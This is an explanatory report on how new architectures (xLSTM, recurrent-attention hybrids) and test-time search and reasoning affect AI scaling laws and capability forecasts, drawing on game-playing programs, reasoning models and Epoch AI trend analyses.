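Models with a fixed-size memory can beat transformers on loss. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* draws on 672 training runs of transformers and xLSTMs, which are LSTM descendants with a table-like memory. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and the largest runs used 8.5 × 10²² operations. The xLSTMs had lower loss than transformers trained with the same compute, across a compute range of nearly five orders of magnitude.

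xLSTMs reach a lower loss than transformers trained with the same compute, mostly because they need less compute per parameter. The best xLSTM for a given amount of compute is therefore larger than the best transformer, and compute-optimal models of both kinds fall close to a single line relating loss to size. The usual formula for training compute, C = 6ND, misses this difference because it omits the compute a transformer uses to compare tokens with each other. For a transformer with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, those comparisons add roughly 15% to training compute in texts of 8,192 tokens and about 245% in texts of 131,072 tokens. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to a transformer's compute when texts are long, even if every parameter is active.

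The xLSTMs were also faster to run. Given a 16,000-token prompt, they produced their first token in 30% to 50% less time than transformers of the same size. The largest xLSTM generated later tokens faster than the smallest transformer did.

The study is good evidence about loss and speed, but it did not test recall. It also does not show how xLSTMs would compare with mixture-of-experts transformers, because the transformers it used were dense models in the style of Llama 2. Three of the five researchers work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM.

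### Restoring a few attention layers

A fixed memory takes little compute and attention is good at lookup, so the obvious remedy is to combine them, and the combination needs few attention layers. In models with 130 million parameters, Waleffe and colleagues found the lowest loss with attention in about 8% of the layers. Their 8-billion-parameter hybrid beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average, and they predicted that it would generate text up to eight times as fast after long inputs.

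After further training on texts of 32,000 tokens, however, the hybrid scored 41.9 on questions that require combining information from several documents, while the transformer scored 48.2. Waleffe and colleagues suspect that irrelevant documents disturb the recurrent memory, which has to store them before the model reads the question. The hybrid did better on another version of the test with different distracting documents.

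Developers have since built larger hybrids. Nvidia's *Nemotron-H* (2025) has versions with 8 and 56 billion parameters. Only 4 of the 52 layers in the smaller version use attention, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models have three recurrent layers for each attention layer, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026).

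The most useful evidence comes from comparing hybrids with closely matched transformers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, trained a hybrid and a full-attention model with the same recipe. The hybrid has 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. It scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 47.2 for the full-attention model. The hybrid also needed up to 75% less memory for stored keys and values, and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of input.

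Merrill and colleagues replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter transformer, with recurrent ones. Their hybrid was trained on about 6 trillion tokens and reached the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens. After the main training run, it was 4.3 points ahead of the transformer in mathematics and 2.5 points behind in programming, though the programming deficit disappeared after a further stage of training. The replaced layers attended to at most 4,096 tokens, so the original model did not use full attention throughout.

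To see how the advantage changes with scale, they fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. The fitted exponents for the two architectures were statistically indistinguishable, and they imply a compute exponent, αβ/(α + β), of 0.115 for the transformer and 0.111 for the hybrid. Transformers had a steeper slope than LSTMs, but these fits show no sign that the hybrid has a steeper slope than the transformer.

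The coefficient B in the penalty for limited data did differ. With all exponents fixed at 0.22, it was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, so the hybrid can reach the same data penalty with (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times fewer tokens. Under Merrill and colleagues' more flexible fit, the projected reduction in tokens is 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times at 70 billion. This increase with size is uncertain. At 10²² operations, the projected difference in loss is 0.042 in the hybrid's favour, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

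### An ability that attention lacks

Recurrence can also add abilities. Merrill and colleagues gave models short programs that repeatedly swap the values of five variables and asked for a final value. The transformer's accuracy dropped quickly as the number of swaps increased, while the recurrent model and the hybrid stayed nearly perfect. The recurrent model did worse at reading one entry from a list of bits, with accuracy falling to 68% at 128 bits, where guessing would give 50%. When the task required both skills, only the hybrid remained reliable.

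Theory predicts the transformer's failure, because attention processes all positions through a fixed number of layers, but a long series of swaps has to happen in order. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is right, no transformer of fixed depth can follow arbitrarily many swaps without writing out intermediate steps.

Some recurrent models, including Mamba, have the same limit. Merrill and colleagues' model succeeds because they doubled the erasing term in the memory update, replacing β with 2β. With a suitable key and β close to 1, one update then swaps two stored values. Without this change, their hybrid's accuracy on the combined task fell to 57% at the longest length. Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 do not include the change, so a forecaster cannot assume that every hybrid has this ability.

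### Effects on cost and capability so far

State-space models have so far changed the computing resources needed for long texts more than the trend in what the best models can do. In the matched comparisons, hybrids equalled or beat transformers on most tests, but the measured reduction in training data was less than twofold. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the switch from LSTMs to transformers improved efficiency by a factor in the hundreds at 2023 budgets.

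The largest test is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes it as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear, with 69 recurrent layers out of 93. Kimi K3 shows that the design works at very large scale, though Moonshot AI said at its launch in July 2026 that it still trailed the most powerful closed models overall. Kimi K3 also differs from Kimi K2 in other ways, so it is unclear how much the recurrent layers contributed to its ability.

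Their effect on memory use is easier to calculate. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that Kimi K3 needs about 24 gibibytes of memory for a million tokens, compared with 2.5 tebibytes for a conventional transformer of the same depth and width. The estimate assumes values for some dimensions that Moonshot AI has not published. Replacing 69 of the 93 attention layers accounts for only about a factor of four in this 107-fold saving. The rest comes from compressing the stored keys and values in the other 24 layers.

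Those 24 layers now need less compute too. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, each of them attends to a selection of up to 2,048 earlier positions instead of the whole text, according to Raschka. The unselected tokens stay stored, so a later step can still look them up.

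## Search and reasoning at test time

A trained network can get better results without any change to its parameters if the program running it uses more test-time compute, which is the computation done before each answer. A chess program uses more of it by examining more positions, and a language model by writing out a long argument before replying. Search is a way of using a network rather than a new architecture. It doesn't change the model's parameter count, training compute or pretraining loss, so a forecast based on any of those figures would predict no change in ability. Such a forecast fails when it is extended from the model alone to the model in use, because it assumes a fixed amount of computation per answer.

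Game programs used search before they used neural networks. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) note in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined over a hundred million positions per second, guided by handwritten rules. AlphaGo later beat the best Go players while examining far fewer positions, because it used neural networks to choose which ones to examine. Games have fixed rules and a clear winner, so researchers could measure how much of a program's strength came from the network and how much from the search.

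### Tree search in Go

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, uses a single residual network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability P for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The simplest way to play is to run the network once and choose the most probable move.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a stronger way, called Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds a tree of possible continuations. For each move in the tree it records n, the number of times it has tried the move, and Q, the average estimate for the positions that followed. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest value of

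Q + cP/(1 + n)

where c is the same for every move from a given position. When the simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path.

Suppose c is 1. A move with Q = 0.50 and P = 0.6 that the program has tried nine times scores 0.56. Another with Q = 0.45 and P = 0.3, tried only once, scores 0.60, so the program simulates it next. If the second move leads to bad positions, its average drops and the search returns to the first. During training, the program ran 1,600 simulations per move in about 0.4 seconds, then favoured the moves it had tried most often.

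AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusted the network so that its move probabilities came closer to the search's choices and its predictions of the winner came closer to the actual result. The improved network then made the next search stronger.

After 40 days of training, the network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, it was rated 5,185. A lead of 200 Elo points predicts winning about 75% of games. By the usual formula, a lead of 2,130 points leaves the weaker player with about one chance in 200,000 of winning, which is too small to check by playing. AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was rated 3,739, so search took the network from well below that level to far above it.

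Silver and colleagues also measured the effect of network design. Switching to a residual network added over 600 rating points, and merging two separate networks into one added about another 600. Together, these changes added fewer points than search did. But the network's rating of 3,055 without search does not show how strong a network trained without search would be, because this network learned from 29 million games played with search.

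### Exchanging training for search in Hex

Search and training can partly replace each other. Jones (2021) trained many AlphaZero-style programs, which combine a neural network with tree search, to play the board game Hex. A program with ten times as much training compute could reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the test-time compute.

For example, if a program needs 2,250 units of compute per move, one with ten times the training needs 150, and one with a hundred times the training needs 10. More training can't reduce the search further once it covers only a single position.

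Search can also replace training at the same ratio. Ten times more search replaces about 7 times more training, and a thousand times more search replaces about 350 times more training. A forecaster who knew only a program's training compute could therefore underestimate its ability as much as if they had understated that compute by a factor of 350. But replacing training with search saves compute only if the program plays few games, because training happens once and search runs at every move.

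Jones found that ratings rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. If Go followed the same rate, which nobody has established, matching AlphaGo Zero's strength without search would take about 18,000 times as much training compute.

Scaling laws work well for these programs when the procedure stays the same. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reviews experiments in which strength at Hex, Connect Four and Pentago rose predictably with training compute. In Connect Four and Pentago, it also rose predictably with network size. The effect of search is predictable too. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to how the rating of one of Jones's programs changed as the search at test time grew. The program had been trained with searches of 64 positions, and the curve accurately predicted results for larger searches. Forecasters can therefore account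 for search if they have data on it and know how much of it people will use.

### Search and stored strategy in poker

Poker programs relied mainly on stored strategies for longer than Go programs did, because the players' cards are hidden. The best move in Go depends only on the position and what can follow, but the right way to play a poker hand also depends on how the player would have acted with other hands. A player who bets only with good cards reveals them, so a program that searches one situation in isolation can choose a strategy that is easy to exploit.

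Developers therefore computed a strategy for a simplified game in advance. They grouped similar hands into buckets and stored one way of playing for each. More buckets gave a more detailed strategy, much as more parameters give a larger network. Noam Brown (2026) recalls in his lecture slides, *RL for LLMs*, that the annual contest between poker programs became a competition to scale up models. Brown was then at Carnegie Mellon University, whose program lost to four professionals in 2015.

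*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) adds search to a poker program. When play reaches a new stage, the program works out a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand. To stop the opponent from exploiting that strategy, the calculation lets the opponent take a payoff instead of playing on, set for each possible hand at roughly what it would earn under good play. Brown and Sandholm tested the method on shortened forms of Texas hold'em. The table shows how much a perfect opponent could win from the program per hand, in thousandths of a standard forced bet, so lower is better.

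| Game | Buckets | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 200 | 88.7 | 9.6 |
| Small flop hold'em | 30,000 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Large flop hold'em | 200 | 283.7 | 49.1 |
| Large flop hold'em | 30,000 | 41.4 | 8.8 |
| Turn hold'em | 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| Turn hold'em | 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

In both flop games, adding search to a strategy with 200 buckets helped nearly as much as using 150 times as many buckets. In turn hold'em, the 200-bucket strategy with search was much harder to beat than one with 20,000 buckets and no search. A simpler search method without protection against exploitation usually did well, but in large flop hold'em with 30,000 buckets it raised the possible loss from 41.4 to 396.8.

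Their program Libratus used this kind of search and beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. Brown and Sandholm (2017) write that stored strategies alone had not been enough for superhuman play. Libratus also repaired gaps in its stored strategy during the match, so the table is clearer evidence for the value of search than the victory is.

Compute used in preparation did not predict success in poker well either. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Libratus used about 15 million core hours to prepare and 1,400 cores during play. Pluribus, a later program that beat professionals at six-player poker, used only 12,400 core hours and 28 cores.

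### Repeated attempts by language models

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give several reasons why language models went without much search for years. Early models were weak enough that improving one answer was a better use of compute than producing many bad ones. Users expected instant replies, and checking an answer was often as hard as writing it. A text can also continue in far more ways than a game has legal moves.

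In a February 2023 interview, Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR*, Noam Brown observed that researchers were scaling up training while the compute per answer stayed fixed. He expected this to change, and thought that a truly general way to use more compute per answer would bring "huge, huge gains".

The simplest way is to let a model try the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

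1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 250 attempts. If it solves the problem only 0.1% of the time, the chance drops to 22%.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested the effect of repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems in which a solution counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each. With 250 attempts each, it solved 56% at least once. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined two stronger models, solved 43%. A forecaster who compared only single-attempt scores would have ranked DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct below that system.

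If every problem had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 20 attempts would have solved 97% of them. The much slower rise to 56% shows that difficulty varied widely and that the model almost never solved some problems. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalysed the same attempts and found that the unsolved share falls as a power of the number of attempts, with an exponent of about 0.12, so ten times as many attempts leave 76% of the unsolved problems unsolved. For a small Llama model on an easier programming test, the exponent was 0.34, and the same increase would leave 46%.

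### Choosing the right answer

A user also has to know which of the 250 attempts is correct. The 56% score requires perfect selection, because the benchmark's own tests pick out the successes. Some problems have a quick and reliable check, such as running a proof through a proof checker, but for others the system needs another way to choose.

Majority voting takes the most common answer from repeated attempts. According to Brown, it raised the score of Google's Minerva model on the MATH benchmark from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the improvement levelled off before 100 attempts. This is expected because if a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more attempts make the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer. With a reliable checker, the same model would have a 99% chance of finding the right answer within 20 attempts.

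*CodeMonkeys* (2025) compared two models in a system that generates and tests many solutions to software problems. On a sample of 100 problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 45.7% and DeepSeek-V3 scored about 6 points lower but cost less than a tenth as much. The cheaper model could make many more attempts for the same money, which would help only if the system could recognise the good ones.

### Training a model to reason at length

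A language model can also use more compute within a single answer. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues found that models solved more problems when the prompt led them to write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive computations it can do for each token. Writing out steps gets around this limit because the model can read an intermediate result back and continue from there.

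At two operations per token for each of its 37 billion active parameters, DeepSeek-V3 uses about 1.5 × 10¹³ operations for an answer of 200 tokens and at least 1.5 × 10¹⁵ for one of 20,000. The longer answer therefore takes at least a hundred times as much compute with the same parameters.

Older models did not make good use of such long answers. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first prominent model trained to do so by reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not published its method in full, but DeepSeek described how it trained a similar model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each question, the model writes 16 answers and a program checks the results. In the simplest case, a right answer earns a reward r of 1 and a wrong one 0. Each answer then gets a score relative to the rest of its group:

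A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group, so the questions must be neither too easy nor too hard for it.

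Brown's slides show that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer and more accurate together during training. The reward did not depend on length, so the model apparently learned to write longer answers because they were more often right.

DeepSeek-R1, the version DeepSeek released for general use, shows how much difference this training can make, because it has the same architecture and number of parameters as DeepSeek-V3. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 and DeepSeek-R1 scores 139.7. The models came out less than a month apart, but the 6.6-point difference is about what conventional models had been gaining in a year. Neither parameter count nor pretraining loss could have predicted it, and pretraining loss also failed to separate GPT-4o from o3.

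OpenAI's charts for o1 showed accuracy rising steadily with both the compute used in reinforcement learning and the compute used per answer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that many people misread such charts because the compute axis is logarithmic. A straight line means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so the compute needed grows exponentially with accuracy.

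Developers have nevertheless kept increasing test-time compute. By Brown's account, o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, and a later OpenAI model that won a gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, while systems in 2026 run for days or weeks. Long reasoning is slow because each step depends on the one before, so some systems also run several lines of work in parallel, which saves time but uses compute less efficiently. Brown concludes that researchers should plot a model's score against compute or time instead of reporting a single number, including in safety tests.

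### GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models of early 2025

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT‑4.5. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it the company's largest model yet and credited its abilities to larger-scale pretraining, "without reasoning". A month earlier, OpenAI had released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. The company published these results for both models and the older GPT-4o.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high setting) |
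|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o in every row, so making the model larger had worked. But o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 in science, one of the two programming tests and especially mathematics. GPT-4.5 did better in multilingual knowledge and freelance programming, which fits its description in OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* as more general-purpose than the company's reasoning models. The pattern resembles that of mixture-of-experts models, where a larger total size seemed to help with recalling facts but not with mathematics.

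Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported that GPT-4.5's capabilities already lagged behind competitors' on the day of its release. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, below DeepSeek-R1 at 139.7, o3-mini at 141.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 141.8. The gap to DeepSeek-R1 is within the margin of error, but DeepSeek-R1 is almost certainly far smaller, so a forecast based on size would have put GPT-4.5 clearly ahead.

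The forecast would have predicted GPT-4.5's own performance well. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, which Meta had released within eight months of one another. Extended to a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, the trend predicted results about as good as GPT-4.5's or slightly worse. The result is similar on Epoch AI's index, where the trend for conventional models stood at 135.6 on the day GPT-4.5 came out. It would have been wrong, however, to assume that the best models would remain conventional.

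These scores also allow a rough estimate of how much extra pretraining compute the change was equivalent to. GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points higher on the index than GPT-4, with ten times the pretraining compute. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.6 points higher than DeepSeek-V3. If compute alone had produced the 11.4-point rise, 6.6 points would be equivalent to 10^(6.6/11.4), or about 3.8, times the pretraining compute. But better methods surely produced some of that rise, so a tenfold increase in compute by itself adds less than 11.4 points, and the gain from reasoning is probably equivalent to more than 3.8 times the compute. The estimate applies only to this mix of benchmarks. It would be much higher on a mathematics test and might be close to one on a test of factual recall.

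### A successor trained with less compute

Training compute rose with every GPT model until GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, though the exact figures are uncertain because OpenAI has not published them. Epoch AI attributes the drop to OpenAI's focus on scaling up post-training, which it did on a smaller model.

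Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining to continue the earlier pattern, in which each new GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the last. GPT-5 instead used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, 12.4 points higher. Ranking the two models by training compute would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

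Epoch AI did not expect GPT-6 to repeat the decrease in training compute. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, and once a developer scales it up enough, the total can rise again. A forecast from training compute might then regain some accuracy, but only if it were fitted to reasoning models.

### The change in the trend

Reasoning models also improved faster than conventional ones had. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to ten conventional models and thirteen reasoning models, each of which had the highest score of any model of its kind when it came out. The conventional line rises by 6 points a year and the reasoning line by 14.

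The reasoning line was also already 4.7 points above the conventional line when o1-mini and o1-preview came out in September 2024, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. Extending the conventional line to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. A forecast from the old trend would have been nearly 19 points too low, equal to almost three years of progress at the old rate.

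Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this acceleration appears elsewhere. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted the performance of later models. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the capabilities index, a combined index of mathematics tests, and METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time). For these three, a separate line for reasoning models predicted best overall, with a jump at the start and a slope two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data do not prove that the change was sudden.

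### Other explanations for the acceleration

It is hard to tell how much of this acceleration came from test-time compute. Epoch AI points out that within a few months, developers let models use more compute per answer and expanded reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 has the same problem, because R1 had additional training as well as longer answers. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, used the same network with and without search.

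Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the steeper line also includes the effects of anything else that developers improved after February 2025, such as pretraining or training data. Reasoning may therefore account for only part of the slope of 14 points a year.

The timing does not fit reasoning models perfectly either. In an earlier analysis of the same index, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1, although it dated a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizons to October. Dates estimated from a few record-setting models are imprecise, so this is only weak evidence against reasoning as the cause, but other improvements in the first half of 2024 may have contributed. Some conventional models also performed unusually well for their size. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI found GPT-4.5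 worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. That model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, was not a reasoning model.

Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. The test asks models to write programs for unusual machine-learning problems, with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such tight limits. The measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change in slope.

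## Whether a new architecture changes the rate of improvement

The steeper line for reasoning models shows faster progress per year, but a forecast from compute depends on progress per unit of compute, which the scaling exponent determines. A new architecture that raises the exponent brings a gain that keeps growing with compute. If the architecture changes only the coefficient, the gain is one-time.

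Researchers disagree about how often a new architecture changes the exponent. LSTMs and transformers had different exponents in both speech and text, but studies of other designs found almost no difference. According to a recent theory, today's language models all share the same exponents.

### Experiments that found equal exponents

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) concluded that better architectures lower the curve of error against training data without making it steeper. The Baidu team trained networks on growing amounts of data and searched for the best model size at each amount. For word prediction, they used between 0.1% and 40% of the One Billion Word collection to compare two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, which pass each word through five processing steps. The four-layer LSTMs were about 1.5%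 less accurate than the two-layer ones, but the loss of all three designs fell with almost exactly the same exponent, 0.0656. Two very different speech-recognition networks also shared an exponent, 0.299.

These exponents describe how loss falls with data, and designs with equal data exponents can have different compute exponents. The parameter count of the best two-layer LSTM grew as the 0.69 power of the amount of data, and that of the best four-layer LSTM grew as the 0.78 power. If compute is proportional to parameters times words, it grows as the 1.69 and 1.78 powers of the amount of data. Dividing the data exponent of 0.0656 by each gives compute exponents of 0.039 and 0.037, so the four-layer design improved slightly more slowly with compute.

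*Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test on English-to-German translation. It compares a standard transformer, a transformer trained as a GPT-style language model, and a hybrid that used a transformer to process the English and an LSTM to generate the German. Each had about 300 million parameters and trained on up to 512 million sentence pairs. A single scaling exponent of about 0.25 fitted all three designs closely.

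With equal exponents, more data can make up for a worse design at a fixed rate. If the designs have coefficients α₁ and α₂ and share the exponent p, the worse one needs

(α₁/α₂)^(1/p)

times as much data. A coefficient 5% higher, with p = 0.25, means about 22% more data at any level of loss, as long as data is the main constraint. Bansal and colleagues cautioned that they did not know whether this would hold for very different architectures. Their hybrid was a mild test, because it kept half of the transformer and most sentences are short enough for an LSTM's memory.

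### A theory of fixed exponents

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, offer a reason for exponents to stay the same. They propose that the loss of a large, well-trained model has the form

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

where τ is training time (the number of steps, weighted by the learning rate), m is the network's width, ℓ is its number of layers and L₀ is the irreducible loss. Architecture and data affect the coefficients c_τ, c_m and c_ℓ, while general mechanisms set the exponents.

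The exponent for training time comes from softmax, which also turns a model's final scores into token probabilities. When one token is much more likely than the rest, its score must be far above the others, and the training signal weakens as the model's prediction approaches the correct probabilities. With an exponent of one third, progress per step is proportional to the fourth power of the remaining loss, so halving that loss makes progress 16 times slower.

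The width term arises because a model represents far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. The directions that represent these concepts have to overlap, and two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The depth term assumes that layers do similar work and average out one another's errors. Averaging ℓ independent errors divides their mean square by ℓ.

A compute exponent follows from these terms. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters, and at the best shape its width and depth grow in proportion. The parameter count N then grows as m³, so the width and depth penalties both shrink as N^(−1/3). The penalty for limited training text shrinks as D^(−1/3), since more tokens mean more training time. Under C = 6ND, the best split makes N and D each grow as the square root of C, which gives

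L − L₀ ∝ C^(−1/6)

The predicted exponent of 0.167 is close to the 0.154 implied by Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, but well above the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured in small transformers. Liu and Gore expect their formula to hold only for large, well-trained models, which might explain the discrepancy.

Liu and Gore tested the formula on three families of language models and found good agreement. When they let the time exponent vary in four models from one family, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.37. All the models were dense transformers, though, so the fits cannot show whether other architectures share the exponents. Liu and Gore call their view a hypothesis. Most rival theories trace the exponents to patterns in the data, and some of those also give architecture no role.

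Liu and Gore expect that mixture of experts and transformers that run the same layers repeatedly will change only the coefficients, provided the underlying mechanisms stay the same. But they think other classes of network with different exponents may exist. LSTMs could belong to such a class, in which case the switch to transformers would not contradict their theory.

### Many designs at several sizes

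Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared a much wider range of designs in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. They counted ten architectures, though their results list twelve, including the standard transformer. Some were close variants of it. The GLU version adds gates to the feed-forward networks, and the mixture-of-softmaxes version blends several probability distributions at the output. The Evolved Transformer came from an automated search, and the Switch Transformer uses mixture of experts. The Funnel Transformer shortens the text between layers, and the Performer uses an approximation of attention that needs less computation. Universal Transformers and ALBERT reuse parameters across layers. Two kinds of convolution and the MLP-Mixer replace attention in at least part of the network.

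Most designs came in five sizes, from tiny to XL. The standard transformer grew from 16 million to 2.9 billion parameters by becoming deeper and wider. Every model, whatever its size, trained for 524,288 steps on web text. Tay and colleagues then trained the models further on language-understanding tasks, including SuperGLUE, a set of difficult reading tests. They trained over 100 models in total. The table shows eight of the designs at two sizes. Its last column gives the slope of a straight line fitted to loss against operations per pass, where a higher number means faster improvement.

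| Design | Loss, small | Loss, XL | SuperGLUE, small | SuperGLUE, XL | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.02 | 1.49 | 65.3 | 81.5 | 0.54 |
| GLU | 1.97 | 1.49 | 67.4 | 82.9 | 0.49 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 1.98 | 1.45 | 67.1 | 81.4 | 0.43 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.04 | 1.55 | 66.2 | 78.3 | 0.44 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.85 | 1.62 | 68.0 | 75.2 | 0.23 |
| Funnel Transformer | 2.11 | 1.61 | 58.5 | 68.0 | 0.47 |
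| Lightweight convolution | 2.10 | 1.75 | 59.9 | 64.1 | 0.32 |
| MLP-Mixer | 2.15 | 1.61 | 55.1 | 58.9 | 0.32 |

The best design depended on model size. The Switch Transformer had the lowest loss at the three smallest sizes, tied with GLU and mixture of softmaxes at the fourth, and fell behind both at XL. On SuperGLUE, it led at the two smallest sizes, GLU led at the third, mixture of softmaxes at the fourth, and GLU again at XL. But models of the same nominal size used different amounts of compute. The XL mixture-of-softmaxes model used 76% more operations per pass than the XL transformer, and the tiny Switch model used 2.7 times as many as the tiny transformer.

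The Evolved Transformer shows that testing an architecture only at small sizes can be misleading. It scored slightly above the standard transformer on SuperGLUE at the two smallest sizes, but 3.5 points below at the next size up and 3.2 points below at XL.

The designs also ranked differently on loss than on test scores. The second-largest standard transformer, the XL Funnel Transformer and the XL MLP-Mixer all had a loss of 1.61, but their SuperGLUE scores were 78.3, 68.0 and 58.9. As ALBERT grew, its loss improved from 2.36 to 2.20, but its SuperGLUE score dropped from 62.0 to 54.1. A forecaster who applied one architecture's relationship between loss and test scores to another would have made large errors here, even with a perfect forecast of loss.

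The standard transformer had the steepest line, but these slopes are not scaling exponents, because Tay and colleagues did not subtract an irreducible loss. A smaller coefficient alone can make such a line shallower, because less of the total loss is then reducible. This could explain part of the result for GLU and mixture of softmaxes. A smaller coefficient cannot explain the result for the lightweight convolution, which had a higher loss than the transformer and still improved more slowly. Either its exponent was lower, its irreducible loss was higher, or the training settings did not suit it.

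The settings are a concern because all the designs used a training recipe close to one for a standard transformer. Tay and colleagues also warn that they scaled up the largest Switch Transformer badly. Their study is strong evidence that a ranking at one size may not hold at another, but weaker evidence about exponents.

### Growing a network during training

In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) tried more carefully to change the exponent. They divided a transformer into early layers, a core and final layers, then tested two main changes.

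One change, the boundary operator, rescales each token's list of numbers before the core and before the final layers, and adds back the output of the early layers. Rescaling restores the relative influence of later layers, which shrinks in an ordinary transformer because the numbers grow as each layer adds to them.

The other change is to make the network deeper during training. In the most successful version, each token passes through two cores at first. After roughly 70% of the training text, the program copies both cores, so each token passes through four. The copies then learn separately. Chen and colleagues reason that networks learn simple patterns first, so much of the computation in a deep network is wasted early in training.

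They trained a series of models of each design with about 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. The table shows compute-equivalent gains over a standard transformer.

| Design | Gain at 10¹⁸ | Gain at 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper transformer, no other change | about 1.08 | about 1.08 |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator, two separate cores | 1.19 | 1.34 |
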